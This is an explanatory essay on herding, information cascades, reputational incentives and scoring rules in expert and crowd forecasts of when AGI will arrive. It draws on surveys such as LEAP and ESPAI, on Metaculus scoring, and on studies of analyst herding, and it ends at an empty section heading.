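# Herding and justified dissent in expert forecasts of AI risk and timelines

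## What herding is and why it matters for forecasts about AI

Forecasters herd when they move their forecasts toward other people's by more than the new information in those forecasts warrants, or because agreement brings a reward. Herding matters when readers judge a question by how many experts agree on it, because a hundred forecasts that influenced one another contain less information than a hundred formed separately. It is hard to assess in forecasts about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches skilled people across most intellectual work. Many AGI forecasters publish their numbers, know one another's work and read the same few reports, and nobody can yet check their predicted dates against an outcome.

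Some forecasters keep making forecasts far from everyone else's, even though they know well what the others think. How much weight these dissenters deserve depends partly on whether the others' agreement comes from many separate judgments or from a few that have been repeated many times.

### The present spread of dates

Published forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than twenty years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the eighth wave of its monthly survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile human professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.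 The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If this happens, the median expert's forecast was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics, gave 2047.

People can easily drop the condition when they repeat the number. If we treat the median answers as one person's view, half of an 80% probability falls by 2050, so the unconditional chance of AGI by then is about 40%. That chance passes 50% sometime between 2050 and 2065.

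Six months later, on November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a very different picture in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, and they expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development by much. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.

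That milestone is narrower than LEAP's, since it concerns AI research alone, but the difference in definition does not explain the gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028, again without a slowdown. LEAP's median expert gave only a 25% chance by 2039 for a milestone that is, if anything, easier. The forecasts were also made at different times, but that explains little of the gap. In April 2026, just before the LEAP survey, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) put the median date for an "automated coder" at mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland). An automated coder is AI so useful that an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

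Wording alone can move a group's forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023. Some were asked about "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. Others were asked about the full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached 50% only in 2116, though the two events are nearly the same. Even within the question about tasks, the forecast reached 50% in 17 years when respondents named a year for a given probability, and in 34 years when they named a probability for a given year. It is therefore worth checking what each group was asked before treating a difference between two sources as dissent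 or a match as confirmation.

### Who makes the forecasts and what they can see

Four sources supply most of the group forecasts about AI, and they differ in how much their participants know of one another's answers.

Metaculus is an open online platform that scores forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Its best-known number is the community prediction, which Metaculus's *FAQ* describes as a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Forecasters can look at this number before they enter their own. Participants now include AI agents, which de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, counted in five of the top ten places of Metaculus's summer tournament in August. Grace and colleagues cite a Metaculus median forecast of 2031 for AGI as of 2025, down from 2039 two years earlier.

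The research organization AI Impacts runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), the source of the 2047 and 2116 dates. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, the organizers of the 2023 round wrote to about 20,000 researchers, everyone who had published in any of six leading venues and whose address they could find, and 15% took part. Respondents answer alone and do not see each other's forecasts. However, the invitation linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have read the previous medians before answering.

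The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 instead had participants forecast first alone and then in teams, where they argued over one another's numbers and wrote up their reasons. Grace and colleagues list 88 superforecasters, 59 specialists in AI, nuclear or biological risk, and 15 general experts on existential risk. Afterwards, the superforecasters' median probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, the AI experts' was 3% and the general risk experts' was 4.75%. People can therefore see each other's forecasts at length and still not converge, though forecasters may have herded within each group.

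LEAP's experts are computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. When it launched in 2025, the panel also included 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panelists fill in each survey individually, but the Forecasting Research Institute publishes the results after each wave, so a panelist who meets a repeated question can look up how the panel answered last time. For the AGI question, the panel's later opinion determines whether AGI counts as having arrived.

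### Four routes to the same number

Published forecasts do not separate a forecaster's independent impression from their all-things-considered view. The independent impression is what the forecaster would believe from their own evidence and reasoning, before allowing for what others think. The all-things-considered view is what they believe after allowing for it. Surveys and platforms mostly collect the all-things-considered view. Statistical independence is stricter than either, because it requires that one forecaster's error give no information about another's. Two people who have never met and who answer separately can fail this test if they have read the same faulty report.

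In October 2026, a hypothetical forecaster named Ana expects a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2034. In November, several well-known forecasters publish dates around 2028, and Ana moves her forecast to 2029.

Ana may have changed her forecast because of shared evidence. Early that month METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. In that case, Ana read the same report as the others and would have written 2029 even if none of them had published anything.

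Ana may instead have updated legitimately. She cannot judge the report herself, but she knows that some of the people who changed their forecasts have studied such data for years. She gives their conclusion as much weight as their knowledge deserves and arrives at 2029.

The cause may instead have been anchoring, which means staying too close to a number one has been shown, whether or not it is informative. In that case, Ana started from the "2028" that the forecast form displayed as a sample answer and adjusted too little. A sample answer of 2045 would have made her forecast later instead.

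Finally, Ana may have herded. In that case, she believed 2032 was the best estimate after giving fair weight to everyone else's views, but she wrote 2029 because 2032 would have looked stubborn.

The record is the same in every case, so an observer who has only the dates cannot tell these histories apart. Real people will often combine several of them.

The events of November 2026 show the difficulty. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. A surprise of this size should move even forecasters who have never spoken to each other, and much of the joint shift toward earlier dates was surely this kind of independent response. But in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a survey of the reactions,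 Mowshowitz (2026) complained that many of these people should have shifted months earlier, because the AI companies had already been describing their internal pace. If Mowshowitz is right, some forecasters had the evidence but waited for a trusted outside body to confirm it. They may have been wary of companies with a stake in the claim, or reluctant to move first. Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, so the same report did not lead everyone to the same conclusion.

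Forecasts had moved together before. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked published AGI forecasts from well-known researchers and found that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date. During 2025, only one of them had done so, and several had moved to later dates. The rapid improvement of coding agents in early 2026 is enough to explain the second shift, and it is the main explanation Kokotajlo and colleagues gave for their own. They also counted it as weak evidence that some researchers at AI companies expected automated AI research sooner than they did. They argued that if nobody inside the companies had expected automated coding by 2029, this would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some insiders do expect it must count a little in its favor. This is legitimate updating because the forecasters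 name the source, explain why it is informative and give it little weight.

LEAP's eighth wave is harder to interpret. The institute asked again how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040, nine months after first asking. Among experts who answered both times, the share whose most probable answer was "technology of the century", on a par with electricity, rose from 38% to 53%. This was also the median expert's answer in the published summary of the first wave. Striking progress in AI over those nine months could explain the shift, but so could the experts' knowledge of what their colleagues thought.

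Thousands of forecasters may also appear to agree because they share a habit, even if no report or colleague influenced them. ESPAI's 2047 was 24 years away when researchers gave that date in 2023, and LEAP's 2050 was 24 years away in 2026. This may be chance, since the two surveys used different definitions and one forecast was conditional. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether the recent shift in survey dates reflects real progress or an old tendency to place AGI some 15 to 25 years away.

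### Why averaging works and when it stops

Herding matters because combining forecasts does not correct it. An aggregate, one forecast computed from many, still usually beats most of the people in it. The Brier score helps explain why. It is the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

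Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 90% chance, another gives it 50%, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.25, which average 0.13. The average of their forecasts, 70%, has a squared error of 0.09. The improvement of 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. Whatever the outcome, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error minus the variance of the forecasts. If the two had already talked each other into 70%, the variance would be zero and the average would be no better than either forecast.

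EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms. The analysis found that collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Metaculus says crowds do well because individual biases balance out, unless the whole group is biased in the same way.

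How much a common error costs can be worked out. Let each of n forecasters give a date that equals the truth plus an error. The errors average zero, each has variance s², and any two of them have correlation r. The average of the n forecasts then has an error whose variance is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, divided by n²:

[n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²[r + (1 − r)/n]

Each error can be split into a part that everybody shares, with variance r·s², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)·s². Averaging shrinks the private part toward zero as the group grows but leaves the shared part unchanged. Taking the median, as Metaculus and LEAP do, does not remove the shared part either, because an error that shifts every forecast by three years also shifts the median by three years.

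With n = 100 and r = 0.3, the variance is s²(0.3 + 0.007) = 0.307·s². The effective number of forecasters, meaning the number of independent people whose average would be as accurate as the group's, is therefore 1/0.307, or about 3.3. It can never exceed 1/r, however many people are in the group.

| Forecasters in the group | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
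| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The value 0.3 is an illustration. Nobody knows r for AGI dates, because estimating it takes many questions with known answers. The formula is also the same whatever causes the correlation, so the average suffers equally if everyone reads the same misleading report or copies the same misguided leader.

Worse, the group looks more certain than it is, because the differences between forecasters reflect only their private errors and not the error they share. If s is ten years, the usual standard error calculated from the spread of the 100 forecasts is about ten months. The true figure is five and a half years. Grace and colleagues avoid one version of this mistake when they point out that their 2023 confidence interval is narrower than the one for 2022 because they had more respondents, not because the predictions had converged.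 The interval describes how precisely they measured the average researcher's opinion, not how accurate that opinion is.

The formula's assumption that forecasters are equally good also fails. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of AI forecasting bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. The ten best bots together finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, while all 274 bots together finished 12.08 points behind. Many of the bots may run on the same few models and so repeat each other's errors, but a lack of skill would produce the same result.

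How much a dissenter improves a group's forecast depends on the dissenter's independence and accuracy. If a new forecaster is as accurate as each member of the group of 100 but makes errors unrelated to theirs, the most accurate weighted average of the group and the newcomer gives the newcomer about 23% of the weight, and the variance falls by the same proportion. A 101st member of the usual kind would barely change the variance. Disagreeing with the group does not establish either independence or equal accuracy, since a dissenter may have read the same reports and made a further mistake. If the newcomer's typical error is twice as large as everyone else's, the best weight drops to about 7%.

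## Why forecasters follow one another

Forecasters can have good reasons to follow one another. A forecaster who believes that others know more will sensibly move toward their views, and one whose employer compares them with colleagues may find it safer to agree. Either way, the group's errors become more alike and its effective number of forecasters falls. Readers can add to the error by counting the same evidence again each time someone repeats it.

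### Information cascades

Rational people can all make the same mistake even when together they have enough information to avoid it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) explained how in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. A cascade begins when someone who has seen what others chose does best to follow them, whatever their own evidence suggests. One of their examples is a referee who learns that another journal has already rejected the paper under review. Because no referee can judge quality perfectly, the earlier rejection is a reason to lean toward rejecting the paper again. A referee at a third journal who learns of both rejections has an even stronger reason.

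Suppose people must say publicly, one after another, whether AGI will arrive before 2040. At the outset, yes and no are equally likely. Each person has done private research that points to the right answer two times in three, independently of everyone else's. They hear the earlier answers but not the research behind them, and they want only to be right. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced goes with their own research.

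Research is twice as likely to point to yes when the true answer is yes as when it is no. Research that points to yes therefore doubles the odds of yes, and research that points to no halves them.

Ben answers first. His research points to yes, which makes the odds 2 to 1, and he says yes. Chloe's research also points to yes. She can infer what Ben found, so her odds are 4 to 1 and she says yes too. If her research had pointed to no, it would have canceled Ben's and she would have said no, so others can infer what she found from her answer.

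David's research suggests the answer is no. Ben's and Chloe's answers put the odds at 4 to 1 in favor of yes, and his own finding halves them to 2 to 1, so he says yes. He would have said yes whatever he had found, so Ella learns nothing from his answer. She starts from the same 4 to 1 odds as David, and her research cannot outweigh them either, so she and everyone after her say yes.

If a hundred people answer in this way, their unanimous answer reflects the research of only two of them. An observer who understands the process should be 80% confident in that answer, but the majority of the hundred private findings would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

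*Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in general, if private research is right with probability p, the cascade is right with probability p²/[p² + (1 − p)²]. When p is two thirds, that is 80%. In the 1992 version of the model, where people with balanced evidence toss a coin, it is 71%. One person working alone would be right 67% of the time, so the crowd adds little.

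Cascades also start early. Ben's and Chloe's findings conflict with probability 4/9, and David then answers as if he were first. The chance that ten people answer without starting a cascade is (4/9)⁵, or under 2%, and on average only 3.6 people contribute their own evidence. The outcome can also depend on the order in which people speak. If two people with evidence for yes speak before two with evidence for no, the result is a lasting yes, and the reverse order produces a lasting no.

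*A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) describes an extreme case. A hundred diners choose in turn between two restaurants, A and B, and everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private tips that favor B, but the one whose tip favors A chooses first. The second diner's tip cancels the first diner's, which leaves the original 51%, so she goes to A too. Her choice is sensible for her, but it hides her tip from the diners after her. They reason as she did, and all hundred end up at A. If she had always followed her own tip, and the diners after her had known it, they would all have gone to B.

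A cascade depends on little evidence, so it is often wrong and easy to break. If one more finding for no became public after Ben and Chloe had answered, the odds would fall to 2 to 1, and the next person with evidence for no would say so. A small piece of news may therefore change many people's minds at once.

### Why cascades weaken when people publish probabilities

Most forecasters of AI publish a probability or a date instead of a yes or no, which lets readers recover much more of the research behind each forecast. With the same research as before, Ben publishes 67% and Chloe publishes 80%. David, whose research points to no, publishes 67%. Ella sees that David halved the odds from 4 to 1 to 2 to 1, so she can infer what he found. She can do the same for Ben and Chloe, so no one's research is lost anymore.

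Bikhchandani and colleagues reach the same result for anyone who picks a number between 0 and 1 to minimize the expected squared error, which the Brier score measures. The best number rises with every increase in the person's confidence, however small, so it always reveals their evidence.

In this ideal case, the hundredth forecast already contains all hundred findings. The average of the hundred forecasts would be worse, because Ben's finding affects all of them and the last person's affects only one. Metaculus partly corrects for this by giving recent forecasts more weight.

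Cascades return if the scale is too coarse. Suppose the earlier forecasts justify 70%, and the next person's research is weak enough to multiply or divide the odds by only 1.1. Their honest forecast is then about 72% or 68%. If they round to the nearest ten, they publish 70% either way, and their forecast no longer reflects what they found. A limit on the scale can have the same effect. If nobody may go above 75%, everyone who is more confident than that publishes 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that any finite set of options eventually produces a cascade, though with enough options it takes a long time to form and is likely to be right.

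Ella also knew which forecasts David had seen and how he had used them, information that real readers lack. When the hypothetical forecaster Ana moved her date from 2034 to 2029, nobody else knew whose dates she had read or how much she trusted them, so nobody could remove their influence from her forecast. Many decisions about AI are also yes-or-no choices, such as whether to fund a project that will be useful only if AGI arrives late.

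Copying can go wrong even when people don't speak in turn. Curty and Marsili (2006), in *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, modeled a population in which each person either does research or adopts the majority view of a few others. When few people copy, the copiers are more accurate than the researchers because they combine many findings. This advantage gives others a reason to stop doing research. By the time the advantage is gone, nearly everyone is copying, and the whole population is wrong as often as a single researcher would be. In one of their simulations, researchers were right 55% of the time, so nearly everyone would then be wrong together 45% of the time.

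### Reputation

People in a cascade are trying to be right, but a forecaster may care more about looking competent. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers who worry about their standing in the job market may copy other managers' investments and ignore substantial private information. This is rational for the managers even though it is wasteful for society.

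The argument depends on how employers judge skill. Suppose that half of all forecasters are skilled and right two times in three, while the rest do no better than a coin toss. Nobody knows who is skilled, including the forecasters themselves. Skilled people see the same evidence, so they are right together or wrong together, whereas unskilled people err at random. Ben and Chloe report honestly and employers believe them. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that Chloe is skilled:

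| What employers observe | Chance that Chloe is skilled |
|---|---|
| Ben and Chloe are both right | 63% |
| Ben and Chloe are both wrong | 55% |
| Chloe is right, Ben is wrong | 44% |
| Chloe is wrong, Ben is right | 22% |
| They agree, outcome still unknown | 60% |
| They disagree, outcome still unknown | 33% |

The probability that both are wrong is 1/3 if both are skilled, 1/6 if only one is, and 1/4 if neither is. The four possible combinations of skill are equally likely, so when both are wrong, the probability that Chloe is skilled is (1/3 + 1/6) / (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 + 1/4) = 6/11, or about 55%.

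In this example, Chloe's reputation doesn't suffer if she and Ben are both wrong. She even looks better than if she alone were right, because a disagreement proves that at least one of them is unskilled. So if her evidence contradicts Ben's, she does best to repeat his answer. Employers who realize this will stop treating agreement as a sign of skill and put her chance of being skilled at 50%, but that is still higher than the 33% she can expect if she disagrees. The last two rows matter most for AGI dates, because a dissenter looks less competent immediately and may wait decades for an outcome.

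The numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that skilled people see the same evidence makes the effect especially strong. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that reputational herding does not require this assumption. Suppose skilled people's evidence is independent and everyone starts out 55% confident in yes. Ben credibly says yes, but Chloe's research points to no. The two findings cancel, leaving her 55% confident in yes. She says yes because it is still more likely to turn out right and make her look skilled. She would be indifferent only if everyone had started at exactly 50%.

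Publishing probabilities does not prevent forecasters from herding to protect their reputations, because a forecaster who believes 60% can still publish 80%. Anonymity might prevent it, since nobody could link a forecast to the person who made it, but it would not stop an information cascade.

Concern for reputation can also lead forecasters to disagree more. Someone who repeats the consensus attracts little attention even when right, so a forecaster who wants to be noticed may exaggerate their disagreement. Theory alone therefore does not show whether concern for reputation makes forecasts more or less alike.

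### What professional forecasters do

Economists have studied the question most closely in analysts' forecasts of company earnings, because there are many such forecasts and the outcomes are soon known. Guedj and Bouchaud (2005), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, examined forecasts for American, European, British and Japanese companies from 1987 to 2004. The forecasts were five to ten times closer to one another than to the actual earnings. Forecasts made a year ahead were about as accurate as assuming that earnings would not change.

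Analysts can make the same error without copying one another. A recession that nobody foresaw makes every forecast too high, however independently the analysts worked. Guedj and Bouchaud concluded that the analysts they studied must have copied one another, because independent analysts with such ambiguous evidence would have disagreed about as much as they erred. That reasoning holds only if the errors came from different readings of the same evidence. A group's error is five times its spread when the correlation r between its members' errors is about 0.96, and ten times when r is about 0.99. Those correlations are very high, but shared surprises could cause much of them. Guedj and Bouchaud also found that errors were correlated among companies in the same industry, as one would expect if shocks hit whole industries.

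Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, designed a test for herding in analysts' earnings forecasts that allows for shared information and common shocks. If analysts report honestly, about half of the forecasts above the consensus should turn out too high and half too low. If they shade their forecasts toward the consensus, earnings will more often come in above these forecasts, and if they exaggerate their differences, earnings will more often come in below them. The same reasoning applies in reverse to forecasts below the consensus. A common shock pushes the results for the two groups in opposite directions, so averaging them removes most of its effect. By this test, analysts' forecasts were too far from the consensus, which is the opposite of herding.

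Other research disagrees. Gualdi and De Martino (2009), in *How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?*, cite an analysis by Krishnan, Lim and Zhou in which about 75% of analysts tended to herd and about 10% did the reverse. *Do Financial Analysts Herd?* tests for an incentive to herd. In its underlying theory, adding forecasters narrows the spread of forecasts if they want to match one another and widens it if they want to stand out. The study used brokerage mergers as a natural experiment and found strong support for an incentive to herd. But monthly exchange-rate forecasts from 1995 to 2024 give mixed results, which lean toward forecasters deliberately keeping their distance from the consensus.

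Whether forecasters depart from the consensus seems to depend on their professional position. Clement and Tse (2005) found that bold earnings forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, and that analysts were more likely to be bold if they were experienced, had been accurate before and worked for large brokerages. This is a reason to listen to bold analysts, but it does not imply that a weak analyst would improve by becoming bold, since the better analysts may have had more reason to trust themselves. *Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) reports strong herding among analysts who have just changed jobs, with no significant overall effect on accuracy.

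Similar forecasts are thus weak evidence of herding, and professionals feel pressure both to conform and to stand out. Nobody can apply Bernhardt and colleagues' test to AGI dates, because it requires known outcomes. A forecaster who names a startling year, whether 2027 or 2100, may be holding back, reporting honestly or exaggerating for attention.

### Counting one source many times

A group can look better informed than it is even if every member is honest and reasons correctly. Under Bayes' rule, a person updates the odds of a claim by multiplying them by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. This ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the ratios together is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another once one knows whether the claim is true.

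Suppose Ana starts with even odds that AGI will arrive before 2035, and ten colleagues then tell her that it will. All ten are repeating one report, which has a likelihood ratio of 2. If Ana treats them as independent sources, she doubles her odds ten times and reaches 1,024 to 1, or 99.9%. The evidence supports only 2 to 1, or 67%. Once one colleague has told her about the report, what the other nine say has a likelihood ratio of 1, because they would repeat the report whether or not it was right.

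People usually have some evidence of their own. If each colleague also had independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, the correct odds would be 2 × 1.1¹⁰, or about 5 to 1. Ana's method would give 2.2¹⁰, or more than 2,600 to 1.

Double counting makes cascades more dangerous. David and Ella know that they are relying on Ben and Chloe and never become very confident. But an outsider who hears a hundred people say yes and treats each answer as independent evidence becomes practically certain. The error can also compound. If the author of the report hears that ten people agree, takes this as confirmation and publishes higher odds, those who defer to the author will raise theirs too, although nobody has learned anything new about AI.

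### Whose AI timelines are people repeating?

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few of the people who state AI timelines (estimates of when advanced AI will arrive) have formed an independent impression. People may then be treating one another's views as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people". This would probably make them overconfident and lead circles of friends to converge on a date without good reason. Clarke proposed that people say whose view they had adopted and how, and ask others how they had reached theirs.

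Clarke presented this as a suspicion and gave no data, but the essay advertised a survey. Clarke and McCaffary (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, reported whom 91 users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, said they deferred to most. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. They named Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky next most often, each about twice as often as anyone below them. Clarke and McCaffary also grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano because they thought the three held views based on similar assumptions or arguments.

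The survey partly supports the suspicion. A handful of names dominated, but many respondents said they relied on themselves, and one commenter had expected less variety. The same commenter pointed out that some of the people named less often probably deferred to those named most, in which case the survey understates the concentration. Another thought that people might be reluctant to admit, even to themselves, that they had no view of their own. One respondent later suspected that what they had called an inside view came largely from the people around them. Respondents had also chosen to take part, and they didn't say how much weight they gave each person they named. The survey therefore cannot show that ten people account for most timelines, either in that community in 2022 or among forecasters now.

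Forecasters can defer to a few people and still forecast well. One commenter on Clarke's essay recalled asking more than a dozen people in 2018 why they expected AI to pass a certain threshold soon. They had heard it from people they trusted, and the prediction traced back to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Their predictions together therefore provided roughly as much evidence as one, but AI did pass the threshold about a year later.

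When many forecasters rely on the same source, they can all repeat its mistakes. Many people relied on Cotra's "Bio Anchors" report, which used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power advanced AI would need. In the LessWrong discussion of Clarke's essay, one participant was surprised that anyone took the report's predictions so seriously, arguing that its methods would have greatly overestimated the computing power needed to match animal vision. Another defended it as the best public model by many measures, but agreed that its estimates of the computing power required were too high by orders of magnitude. Overestimating this requirement makes AGI look further away, so people who copied the report would all have predicted AGI too late.

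Trust also determines whom a community ignores. Another comment described "anti-deference", in which people concerned about AI risk dismiss skeptics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, or even expect AGI sooner because a skeptic doubts it. If this happens, a community's timelines can converge partly because its members all discount the same critics.

### Would publishing independent impressions help?

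Asking forecasters for both their independent impression and their all-things-considered view would remove one kind of double counting. Suppose Ben and Chloe start from even odds and have independent evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2 for Ben's and 3 for Chloe's. They talk, and each arrives at 6 to 1. A reader who treats these views as independent multiplies them and gets 36 to 1. If Ben and Chloe also publish their impressions, 2 to 1 and 3 to 1, the reader can multiply those instead and get the correct 6 to 1.

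The method fails if the impressions rest on some of the same evidence. For example, Ben and Chloe may have read the same report, with a likelihood ratio of 2, and only Chloe may have other evidence. The correct odds are then 3 to 1, but readers couldn't work that out from the two impressions alone. Clarke's proposal that forecasters name their sources handles this problem better, because readers can then see which evidence to count only once.

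Forecasters may also be unable to separate the two views. One commenter on Clarke's essay objected that people who think they are responding to technical arguments are often deferring to whoever made them. The arguments are also filtered, since a person who expects AGI soon may never mention the best reasons to expect it later. Clarke replied to another commenter that an independent impression may include other people's arguments, as long as one finds them convincing on their merits. This definition is workable, but impressions formed from the same arguments will still share errors. Another comment warned that the two views tend to blend over time.

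Some forecasters already try to keep their independent impressions separate from views that defer to others. One, who expects AI research to be automated soon, publishes probabilities close to an independent impression to avoid starting a cascade, and adds that full deference would make the forecast somewhat later and more uncertain. This impression is informative because the forecaster has thought about the subject for a long time. Clarke's examples of honest reporting also include someone who put their own numbers into the Bio Anchors model after thirty minutes' reflection, and such an impression may contain little besides the model and some noise. A reader who gave every published impression equal weight would therefore draw on more independent views but form a less accurate estimate.

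Publishing both an independent impression and a final forecast does not reduce reputational pressure either. Chloe can shift her impression toward Ben's as easily as her final forecast, and if a platform scores only the final forecast, she has little reason to be careful about the impression.

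## How scoring rules reward agreement or disagreement

Some ways of scoring forecasters reward copying the crowd or exaggerating one's distance from it. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. Under the Brier score, which is proper, someone who believes 30% but reports 50% raises their expected squared error by 0.04, the square of the gap between the two numbers. However, forecasting platforms rarely reward forecasters on their Brier scores alone. Platforms compare forecasters with one another, add up scores over many questions or give a prize to the best, and any of these can change what a forecaster who wants to do well should report.

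### When copying the crowd pays

A relative Brier score is a forecaster's own Brier score minus the average score of the others on the same question, so a negative score is better than the others' average. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) proved in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that under this rule, someone who knows nothing about a question does better by submitting the crowd's average than by leaving the question blank.

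Suppose two rivals forecast 10% and 50%, and Ana submits their average, 30%. If the event happens, the rivals' squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, and Ana's is 0.49. If it doesn't happen, theirs average 0.13 and hers is 0.09. Either way, her squared error is 0.04 lower than their average, and 0.04 is the variance of the two forecasts. An average forecast always beats the forecasters' average squared error by this variance, so copying the average helps most on the questions where people disagree most, and it doesn't help when they all agree.

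The proof only compares copying with silence, and reporting an honest forecast can be better than both. If Ana has done some research and believes 60%, she expects to beat her rivals' average score by 0.13 if she reports 60%, but by only 0.04 if she copies them. The rule mainly encourages copying by people who have no view of their own. The guarantee also holds only for copying the mean. If three rivals say 10%, 10% and 70%, their median is 10%, and anyone who copies it scores 0.24 worse than the rivals' average if the event happens. Metaculus displays a median, so copying it usually has a positive expected gain, but the gain is never guaranteed.

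Copied forecasts make the crowd slower to respond to news. Suppose ten people study a question and settle on 30%, and ninety others copy them. If news then moves the ten to 60%, the average of all hundred rises only to 33% until the copiers update, and the median doesn't move. Sempere and Lawsen thought this happened in practice, because people who copy out of laziness seldom update. Metaculus reduces the problem by giving recent forecasts more weight. Sempere and Lawsen also suggested scoring everyone who skips a question as if they had forecast the crowd's median, so that copying would earn no more than skipping.

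Platforms that rank people by their average Brier score discourage them from answering uncertain questions. To protect their ranking, a forecaster whose average is 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know the probability exactly, because answering would worsen their expected average. Many questions about when AGI will arrive fall within that range, so a well-informed forecaster may have a reason to avoid them.

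Competition also discourages forecasters from explaining their numbers, since their reasons could help their rivals. Sempere and Lawsen found that nine of the top ten forecasters on Metaculus had commented on 21% or fewer of the questions they had forecast. One top-ten forecaster reported commenting less over time after realizing that it was better for them not to share. The organizers of a $50,000 Metaculus tournament on AI progress began requiring at least three comments from each participant.

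### Metaculus's Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus now bases its scores on the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. This rule is also proper, and it penalizes confident mistakes more than the Brier score does. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains the two main versions.

The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance, which is 50% on a yes-or-no question. A forecast of 80% earns 68 points if the answer is yes and loses 132 if it is no. If the crowd says 80% and is well calibrated, someone who copies it can expect about 28 points. Metaculus explained when it introduced the score that the Baseline leaderboard adds up points across questions, so a person can climb the leaderboard by copying the crowd on hundreds of questions. Sempere and Lawsen had noticed the same weakness in an earlier points system. One of them, a top-50 forecaster on the site,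 thought that a newcomer who mindlessly copied the median could reach the top 100 within a few months.

The Peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else. The Peer scores on a question add up to zero, so when one forecaster gains points, others lose them. If two rivals forecast 10% and 50% and Ana submits their average, 30%, she earns 29 points if the event happens and 4 if it doesn't.

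Metaculus acknowledges that users could get "decent scores" by always copying the community prediction. Its older Relative score prevented this by comparing each forecast with the median of the others, and anyone who copied that median scored zero. But the median is hard to beat, so most forecasters had negative scores, which Metaculus said demoralized many of them and discouraged people from entering tournaments. The newer Peer score gives more forecasters a positive result, but it also rewards copying.

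To discourage copying, Metaculus hides the community prediction when many questions open, and it has sometimes given extra weight to forecasts made during that time. It can also calculate a "spot" score, which by default counts only the forecast a person has in place when the community prediction appears. The hidden period usually lasts two or three days, though it can last weeks in some tournaments. That is a substantial part of a question that closes in a month, but a question about the arrival of AGI can stay open for decades. If Metaculus averages the score over the whole period, the first few days hardly affect it, so the spot score would work better for such questions.

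### Why a single prize rewards exaggeration

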